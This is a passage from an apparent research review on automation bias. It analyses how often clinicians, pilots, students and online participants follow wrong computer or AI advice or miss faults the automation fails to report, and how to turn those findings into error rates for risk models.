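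The computer may have made residents more confident in a diagnosis they had already reached. Among those who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the false printout and 25% without it. This explanation is uncertain because it rests on one ECG and a subgroup of the residents. Still, an analyst who defines the human failure event as "the doctor misreads the ECG" would record no effect, even though the rate of unnecessary procedures tripled.

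In hospital records, doctors left a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation uncorrected for 24% of the patients who received one, according to *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Bogun and colleagues reinterpreted 2,298 ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found the label wrong on 442 (19%), from 382 patients. The doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the error for 92 of those patients.

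The true rate could be higher. Bogun and colleagues describe these 92 failures as leading to changes in the patients' care, so they may have left out doctors who accepted the false diagnosis but did nothing about it. They report that 90 patients had unnecessary tests and 39 received inappropriate treatment. Those 39 are 10% of the 382 patients, although Lindow and colleagues later wrote that care had changed for 42% of patients, which matches 39 out of the 92.

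Two later sets of records show how much the rate varies between workplaces. In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 hospital ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, doctors there had corrected 85% of the computer's false diagnoses, so they accepted 15%.

Lindow and colleagues examined 988 ECGs from 31 Swedish primary care centres, all of which the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter. The computer was wrong on 89 (9%). The patients' records contained the doctor's interpretation for 77 of these, and the doctor had accepted the error in 36 (47%). The rate for all 89 lies between 40% and 54%, depending on how many of the other 12 errors the doctors accepted.

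Primary care doctors are generalists who read fewer difficult ECGs than hospital specialists, which may explain their higher rate. In nine cases they asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. The Swedish ECGs may also have been harder to read, and the Swedish centres used different software from Bogun's hospital. The gap is smaller if only harmful treatment counts as a failure. Twelve of the 77 Swedish patients (16%) started an anticoagulant they did not need, while 10% of Bogun's patients received inappropriate treatment of any kind.

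The field studies did not measure how often doctors misread the same ECGs without the computer's diagnosis, so they can't show how many of these errors the computer caused. When the residents in Tsai's study did not see the computer's diagnosis, they still misread 43% of the ECGs it had got wrong, and some doctors in Bogun's hospital would presumably also have misread theirs without it. The three acceptance rates cover only cases in which the computer reported an abnormal rhythm that was not there, so they don't show how often doctors miss atrial fibrillation that the computer failed to report.

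### Pathologists and an AI estimate

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work, so an overestimate can lead to a test that wrongly shows no mutation. The AI was a working system, not a simulation. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and had substantial errors on the rest.

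The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a right answer that matched the AI's. But the experts' average error fell with the AI, from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Whether the AI helped therefore depends partly on whether one measures the size of the errors or how often the answers were on the wrong side of 25%.

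As with the general practitioners, the 7% is a share of all cases, so it understates how often the experts followed wrong advice. If the AI had misclassified five of the 20 images, the experts would have had 140 opportunities to follow wrong advice and would have done so 27% of the time. With ten misclassified images, the rate would be 14%.

The 7% figure may also overstate the AI's influence, because estimates of tumour cells made by eye are notoriously inconsistent. Someone who says 23% one week may well say 27% two weeks later without any advice. If the new estimate was wrong and the AI was wrong in the same direction, the researchers would have counted the change as automation bias. The experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without the AI, so we don't know how many such changes to expect.

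Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has seen to pull their own estimate towards it. They fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate is a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Leaving aside the model's constant and random variation, the result was:

final estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29% and cross the 25% line. An expert who first said 10% would move to about 23% and stay below it. Both would have given the AI the same weight, but if the true value was low, only the first would have made an error. This is one reason an analyst can learn little about clear cases from error rates on borderline ones.

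Whether a weight of 0.44 is a bias is debatable. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better answer than either alone, so an expert who gave the AI almost half the weight could be behaving sensibly. But the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own. The 0.44 may also be an overestimate. The AI's estimates and the experts' second estimates both track the true value to some extent, so the model would give the AI some weight even if the experts had ignored it.

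The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They made 19 harmful changes out of 280 both with and without it. But they gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure (0.48, up from 0.41), and when they followed it to a wrong answer, they ended up further from the truth, by an average of 28 points instead of 19. The difference in severity is only suggestive, because there were just 19 cases in each condition.

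### Wrong diagnoses from AI models

Before language models became common in medicine, researchers tested how wrong AI diagnoses affect clinicians by building models with known faults. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 points lower with the biased model. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model made no significant difference, unlike in the study of six breast radiologists.

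Language models add a difficulty because they can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wished. One group could see the model's unaltered suggestions. For the second group, the researchers inserted clinically serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately.

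This trial is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead physicians, because it assigned the advice at random. It can't be used to calculate an excess error rate, because the comparison group had the model's normal advice instead of working unaided. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice, and it can be much larger than the harm alone. Tsai's residents, for example, were 20 points more accurate with correct computer diagnoses than with incorrect ones, but only 9 points less accurate with incorrect ones than when unaided. Physicians in the trial could also choose not to consult the model, so the trial measures the effect of making bad advice available, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of reading it.

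Physicians do not always adopt a language model's suggestions. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little. Physicians who follow little of a model's good advice are also partly protected from its bad advice, so a model they consult more readily could increase both their accuracy and their commission errors.

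### Why the rates differ so widely

Case difficulty affects both the conditional rate and the baseline. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most clinicians would get right unaided, so the baseline is low and wrong advice can produce a large excess of errors. Real software may fail on cases that are also hard for people, which leaves less room for its advice to add errors. In Alberdi's study, unaided readers missed 54% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. But in Tsai's study, unaided residents did about as well on the ECGs that the computer misread as on the others.

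Clinicians who answer before they see the advice may be harder to mislead, because they have their own judgement to compare it with. The airline pilots who sketched their own routes first were less likely to choose the computer's poor proposals. However, the medical studies in which clinicians answered first were also the ones that reported changes as a share of all cases. That alone would make their rates look low, so they are weak evidence that answering first protects clinicians from wrong advice.

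The ECG records only partly support the idea that clinicians are more careful with real patients than in experiments. The hospital rates of 15% and 24% are well below the 52% for Tsai's residents, but the Swedish rate of 47% is not. Doctors at work can also consult the patient's history, an earlier ECG or a colleague, and experiments often remove these. An analyst should check which of them will be available in the job being modelled.

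How easily a clinician can check the advice probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can inspect quickly, such as a spot on a mammogram. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. The weak effect of false marks on mammogram readers fits this idea, though Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly. The prescribing experiment is a partial counterexample. Students followed most of the false alerts even though a drug reference was one click away, so an easy check isn't enough if clinicians don't think it worth making.

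The unaided baseline may change after an aid has been in use for some time. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall. If the doctors' unaided skill did decline, measuring the baseline among regular AI users would understate the excess error rate.

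The table gives conditional error rates except where a cell states another measure.

| Study | Task | Error | Unaided baseline | Rate when the aid was wrong | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Detecting cancers that software left unmarked | Omission | 54% | 79% | 25 points |
| Taib and colleagues | Detecting cancers that AI missed | Omission | 29% | 61% | 32 points |
| Tsai and colleagues | Reading ECGs | Commission | 43% | 52% | 9 points |
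| *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* | Recommending a heart procedure | Commission | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Diagnosing breathing failure | Commission | 27% | 38% | 11 points |
| Bogun and colleagues | Correcting false atrial fibrillation, hospital records | Commission | None | 24% | Unknown |
| Bae and colleagues | Correcting false atrial fibrillation, hospital records | Commission | None | 15% | Unknown |
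| Lindow and colleagues | Correcting false atrial fibrillation or flutter, primary care records | Commission | None | 47% | Unknown |
| Goddard and colleagues (2014) | Prescribing | Commission | 50% wrong before advice, all cases | Right to wrong: 5% of all cases, about 17% of those with wrong advice | Not comparable |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells | Commission | No repeat without AI | Right to wrong: 7% of all cases | Not comparable |

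## How often do people miss faults that reliable automation fails to report?

The clinicians in most of these experiments judged one case at a time, whereas pilots and control-room operators often do other work while automation monitors for faults. Nothing alerts them when the automation misses one. In laboratory simulations of this work, people often miss a third or more of the faults that the automation fails to report. Researchers disagree about whether this shows carelessness or a sensible division of attention.

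### Watching the gauges while flying

Psychologists often study this problem with a simulation in which a person has several tasks to do at once and automation handles one of them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while the automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

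The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the automation detected. This share stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants in the constant groups detected 33% of the malfunctions that the automation failed to detect, compared with 82% in the variable groups, so they missed 67% and 18% respectively. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

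When monitoring was their only task, people detected nearly every failure, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They could evidently see and understand the malfunctions, but they missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

These figures don't include an unaided baseline, in which people would steer, manage fuel and watch the gauges without automation. The single-task condition removed the competing tasks but kept the automation. The 49-point gap between the other two conditions measures the effect of constant reliability, not of having an aid. An analyst can use 67% as a conditional error rate for a similar job, but can't tell from it how many of the misses the automation caused.

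### Silent failures and wrong directives

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment with 80 undergraduates included an unaided group. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Those with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it.

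The aid also gave six wrong directives, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map never were. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%).

Individuals differed widely. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six wrong directives and ten followed two or fewer. If every student had followed each directive with the same 65% probability, only about three would have followed all six. Multiplying 65% by itself would underestimate how often one operator follows repeated bad advice, because someone who follows the first wrong directive is more likely than average to follow the next.

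Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student on the 88 events it handled correctly and added about six on the other 12. If all errors matter equally and students would respond the same way to a less accurate aid, such an aid would help overall only if it was wrong about fewer than one event in five. But a safety analyst can rarely treat all errors as equal, and the six that the aid adds may be more dangerous than the 11 it prevents.

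The total also shows that the students added little as a backup. Someone who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The average student caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but lost five points on events where the aid was right, perhaps by responding too slowly or pressing the wrong button.

Skitka writes in her discussion that students with the aid had "only a 65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, which implies an omission rate of 35% instead of 41%. The 41% is more likely to be correct, because it fits her other results. If students caught 3.56 of the six events, then adding the 2.08 wrong directives they resisted and their 83.03 correct responses on the remaining events gives exactly 88.67. Students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, so she may have copied the wrong number. In addition, the degrees of freedom in her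 test of omission errors imply 64 participants, while those in her other comparisons imply 79, and she does not explain the difference.

The 3% baseline is low partly because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as a success, even a wrong one. Students without an aid failed to respond correctly to 18% of the 88 other events, and the six should have been no easier for them, since they had no aid to announce any of the events. The probability that an operator fails to respond correctly is therefore likely to be higher than 3% without an aid and higher than 41% with one.

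Skitka also writes that students who considered the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but her correlations show the opposite. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). The opposite result makes more sense, since people who doubt an aid have more reason to check it. The errors could also have affected how students rated the aid, because a student who followed all six wrong directives without noticing would think it had made few mistakes.

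On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce, so too much trust in its accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Errors were more closely related to how students saw their own role. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66).

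Adding a second person did not solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students do the task alone and 48 pairs do it together. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs, like most real crews, had no one free just to watch the gauges. Participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong directives, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. As with the professional crews, an analyst should not treat the two people's errors as independent.

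### Wrong diagnoses in simulated process control

Skitka's results don't show whether a student who missed a red gauge had looked at it. Researchers can find out by hiding each reading until the participant clicks on it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system that they designed to resemble a control-room operator's work.

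The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, an alarm sounds and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Participants could have an automated aid that named the fault. To check its diagnosis, they had to open two to four readings, and for the hardest faults they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

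Here the aid announced every fault but could give the wrong cause, so accepting a wrong diagnosis was a commission error. The click records still matter for missed faults because they show whether people who fail to catch an aid's mistake have looked at the evidence.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours and returned for a second session. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

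Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) ordered the repair that its wrong diagnosis called for. The rates for the three versions ranged from 36% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. One of the 14 students without an aid (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the error rate was about 36 percentage points higher with the aid. With only 14 people in that group, its true error rate could be as high as about a third. On the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, students who had it were right almost every time, while those without it were right about 91% of the time.

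In the second experiment, 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid, which proposed a repair and carried it out once the student agreed. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis (20%), as did two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once (5%). In the first experiment, five of the 14 students using the same version had accepted its wrong diagnosis (36%), so the lower rate in the second may be due to chance. Across the two experiments, between 14% and 50% of the students in each group followed the first wrong diagnosis they received, and earlier experiments with the same simulation found rates from 21% to 75%.

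### People who looked and still missed it

According to the click records, many of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it. This was true of 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment and five of the 11 in the second. Over half of these errors (16 of 29) therefore did not happen because students had left those readings unopened.

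Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. This suggests that the students who missed it looked at the readings without taking in what they meant, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing."

To test this, the researchers stopped the second experiment for each student once the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had checked everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been far too low. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain ignoring them. Only four of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble remembering,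 so the questions were not simply too hard.

These results come from five people, and memory errors could also explain them. The fault that the aid wrongly named would have left the nitrogen flow normal, so a student might have seen the low reading, failed to grasp its importance, and later remembered the normal flow that the diagnosis implied. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that had never appeared. Manzey and colleagues asked their questions immediately, which left less time for memory to change, but they can't rule out this explanation.

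A completed check may provide little protection. If a plant requires operators to open three readings before accepting a diagnosis, the plant can confirm from its records that they opened them, but not that they would have noticed a contradiction. An analyst who gives the check full credit in a risk model will underestimate the commission error rate.

### The attention account

Manzey and colleagues explain these errors with a theory that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010. People have limited attention, and manual tasks such as steering need it continuously. An automated task seems to run by itself, so people shift their attention away from it. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes them more likely to do it again. When the automation fails, they either don't look at the relevant information or look at it without thinking about it. The theory covers omission errors and most commission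 errors, but not those made by people who understand the contradictory evidence and reject it.

Parasuraman's results fit this well. People caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do, and detection took time to get worse. The effect of an early failure also fits. In Manzey's second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97% of the readings needed to check its later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for students who had not. The students who had seen the failure stayed more cautious even as their trust in the aid partly recovered.

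Other results don't fit the theory well. If each success makes people less attentive, more of them should have been misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, the wrong diagnosis misled three of 22 after 20 correct ones and six of 22 after five. That difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Students also did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In Skitka's study, students with the aid steered no better than those without it, although they should have if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the steering. Perhaps they were already steering as well as they could, or perhaps their attention had drifted away from the simulator altogether.

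### Can it be reasonable to miss a fault?

Psychologists often call poor monitoring of automation "complacency", a word that implies blame. Neville Moray, who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, and should look least often at those that rarely need action. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable system fails. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would check. On this view, complacency means checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed.

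Four of the six failures that the aid did not report in Skitka's experiment involved gauges, which stayed in the red for ten seconds. To be sure of catching all four, a student had to look at the gauges every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the experiment. About one look in 100 would reveal a failure that the aid had missed. If each look makes the steering slightly worse, looking is worthwhile only if missing a failure is at least 100 times as bad as that slight worsening. (Looking half as often would catch about two of the four, so the chance that any one look reveals a failure would stay the same.) Skitka does not report telling students how to weigh a missed gauge against poor steering, so a student who ignored the gauges may have been careless or may have made a reasonable choice.

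Parasuraman's findings could also reflect reasonable choices about how often to check the automation. People with only one task lose nothing by watching it constantly, and people whose automation keeps changing in reliability have good reason to check it more often. However, some participants in the constant condition had automation with consistently low reliability, and Moray's argument is a much weaker justification for checking rarely in their case.

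The argument is also weaker for commission errors. To catch a fault the aid doesn't report, a student has to keep looking without knowing when it will happen. When the aid gives a wrong directive, the student knows when and where to look and needs to look only once. Skitka's students still followed 65% of the wrong directives, which is hard to explain as an efficient use of attention.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson took up Moray's challenge by defining a standard. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a multitask flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each strategy. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which weakens the argument that people can reasonably look less often at a reliable system. When they applied the model to earlier data, people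 with constant, highly reliable automation had used strategies with higher penalties. But those people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Whether reliability changes the best strategy also depends on the penalties in the model, and in the gauge example, more reliable automation does make each look less worthwhile.

Manzey and colleagues used a simpler standard, which was whether a person opened every reading needed to confirm or disprove a diagnosis. By this standard, 13 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis were complacent, because they skipped at least one needed reading. The other 16 opened them all and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Moray was right about these students in the sense that their mistakes did not come from checking too little, but they weren't saving effort for other tasks either. Requiring them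 to check more would not have helped.

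## How often do people follow wrong AI advice in online decision experiments?

Most of the experiments with pilots, clinicians and students had a few dozen participants. Experiments in human-computer interaction often have several hundred, because researchers run them online and pay people through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The published rates of following wrong AI advice in these experiments range from 0% to more than 60%. Some of that variation comes from real differences in tasks and designs, but much of it comes from what the researchers chose to count.

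### The usual design

In these experiments, a participant typically answers a series of questions with known answers, such as whether a review is positive or which exit leads out of a maze. An AI recommends an answer to each question, and the participant makes the final choice. The researchers select the questions, or simulate the AI, so that the advice is wrong at a fixed rate, usually between about 15% and 35%. Some researchers also ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides what to do.

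The AI in these experiments recommends something every time, so it never misses a problem silently. The experiments can therefore inform estimates of commission errors, but they provide almost no evidence about omission errors.

### One dataset, six rates

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, contrasts overreliance on wrong advice with underreliance, another term for override errors. There are several ways to count overreliance.

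Suppose participants make 1,000 judgements on questions with four possible answers, and the AI is wrong in 200 of them. Before seeing the advice, participants choose the right answer in 120 of those 200, the AI's wrong answer in 50, and a different wrong answer in 30. After seeing the advice, they switch to the AI's wrong answer in 36 of the 120 and 12 of the 30, and change no other answers.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Result |
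|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's wrong answer | (36 + 50 + 12) ÷ 200 | 49% |
| Final answers that are wrong in any way (the conditional error rate) | (98 + 18) ÷ 200 | 58% |
| The same, minus the error rate before the advice (the excess error rate) | 58% − 40% | 18 points |
| Switches to the AI's answer, among those who first disagreed with it | 48 ÷ 150 | 32% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, among those who were first right | 36 ÷ 120 | 30% |
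| Changes from right to wrong, as a share of all judgements | 36 ÷ 1,000 | 3.6% |

Most of these measures have been published as a rate of overreliance or automation bias. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switches among people who first disagreed with the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counts everyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong. It also gives an "over-reliance" rate for a control group that had no AI, which is the unaided baseline. The changes reported for general practitioners and pathologists were shares of all judgements.

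The most common measure is probably how often people's answers match the AI's wrong answer, which also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. Someone guessing at random would match it 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time on a yes/no question.

Other researchers compare good switches with bad ones. Suppose that in the 800 judgements where the AI is right, participants are wrong at first in 320 and switch to the AI's answer in 160. They then take good advice in 50% of the cases where they need it. Suppose they also keep a right answer against bad advice in 84 of 120 cases, or 70%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls these rates correct AI reliance and correct self-reliance, respectively. Researchers need both, since a participant who ignored the AI would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. The AI raises overall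 accuracy in this example from 60% to about 72%, but a risk model still needs the conditional error rate.

When the answer is a number, such as a percentage of tumour cells, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Converting the weight into an error probability requires deciding how far from the truth an estimate must be to count as a failure.

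### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people from Mechanical Turk looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In the conventional designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other designs were meant to make participants think for themselves. In one they had to answer before they saw the advice, in another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows which ingredient participants chose to remove when the AI had picked the wrong one.

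| Design | Right | The AI's wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable | 51% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Designs that prompt thought | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Prompting people to think is usually reported to have cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. The relevant figures for a risk model are the error rates when the advice was wrong, which were about 92% without prompting and 73% with it. The error rate for unaided people was 51%, so wrong advice added roughly 41 percentage points without prompting and 22 with it.

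If a response counts as overreliance only when the participant also chose the AI's top-ranked replacement ingredient, the rates fall to 30% and 26%, and the difference is no longer significant. The rates fall because many participants accepted the wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement, so the stricter measure excludes them.

The same problem affects comparisons between people. Participants were scored on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was shown immediately, those in the upper half followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. Yet the two groups chose correctly about equally rarely (8% and 9% of the time), because the lower half made more mistakes of their own. Their error rates in a risk model would therefore be almost identical, despite the large difference in overreliance.

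This experiment is weak evidence for making people decide first, though it is often cited for that. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so the 48% is not specific to deciding first. The three designs also did not improve overall accuracy compared with conventional designs. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the three designs, 56% with the conventional ones and 42% without AI. These totals imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time with the three designs and about 72% with the conventional ones, so the designs reduced errors when the advice was wrong but added some when it was right. Participants also tended to do best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make those designs hard to introduce at work.

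### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can notice bad reasoning when an AI explains its answers. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy when working alone.

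Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not make participants more accurate. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with highlighted words that explained the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they mostly made the advice more persuasive. Better explanations, written by one of the researchers, didn't help either.

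The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, showing an explanation of its answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less. Participants received feedback after every answer, which would have made this easier to learn than in most jobs.

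Showing the AI's confidence may also lead people to accept its errors. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the AI's confidence, about a quarter said they tended to accept the answer when confidence exceeded a cutoff, usually above 80%. Anyone who does this consistently will accept every error the AI makes with confidence above their cutoff.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as answering the question. If so, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. To test this, the researchers asked 731 people on Prolific which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route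 highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took effort to solve alone. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it through the maze is tedious. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

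In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the AI's wrong answers. With so few people, the share who would follow a wrong answer at least once could still be as high as about one in five. The result also depends on the researchers' decision to give every wrong answer an explanation that visibly proved it wrong, whereas real AI systems can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Even visible proof didn't help many of the students in Manzey's life-support simulation, but a blue line through a wall is much easier to interpret than a low nitrogen reading.

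### Newer results

These three experiments predate the everyday use of chatbots, but recent results with conventional AI advice are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they followed about 61% of the wrong advice and overrode about 28% of the correct advice. Explanations and more detailed advice changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

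*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted people who were right, they gave up the right answer in 20% of cases. When it correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

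The 20% rate excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, so it can't be compared directly with the 61% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people initially disagreed with its wrong answer in only 13% of all cases, so they had reached the same wrong answer themselves in roughly 43% of the cases where it was wrong. Adding the people who switched to the wrong answer gives an error rate of about 55% when the AI was wrong. A direct comparison of accuracy with and without advice suggests that wrong advice added only about 5 points, which would put the rate nearer 49%. The 55% figure is based on the assumption that nobody who agreed with the AI changed their mind, which may explain part of the difference.

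Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person's answer matched the AI's 53% of the time. The cases that the AI got wrong were often hard for people too, even without its advice.

Advice from language models is harder to score because people can edit it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used a language model to write answers to questions about company benefits and policies, with a reference document to check against. Each person completed eight tasks. Statements the model made up lowered the quality of the finished answers. Features designed to make people think first improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce that harm.

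Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. They neither accepted nor rejected the advice, so the usual measures don't apply. An analyst could instead define the human failure event as "a false statement from the model remains in the final text", which would count these answers as failures even though they also contain the correct information.

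### Do these rates apply to professionals?

On some of the tasks, people may have too little information to tell that the advice is wrong. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help they were right 51% of the time, barely above chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Following wrong advice on that task is mostly a failure of the aid, not a commission error. In the maze tasks, by contrast, all the evidence is on the screen. Before applying a rate from these experiments elsewhere, an analyst should check how well people did without the AI on the cases where it was wrong.

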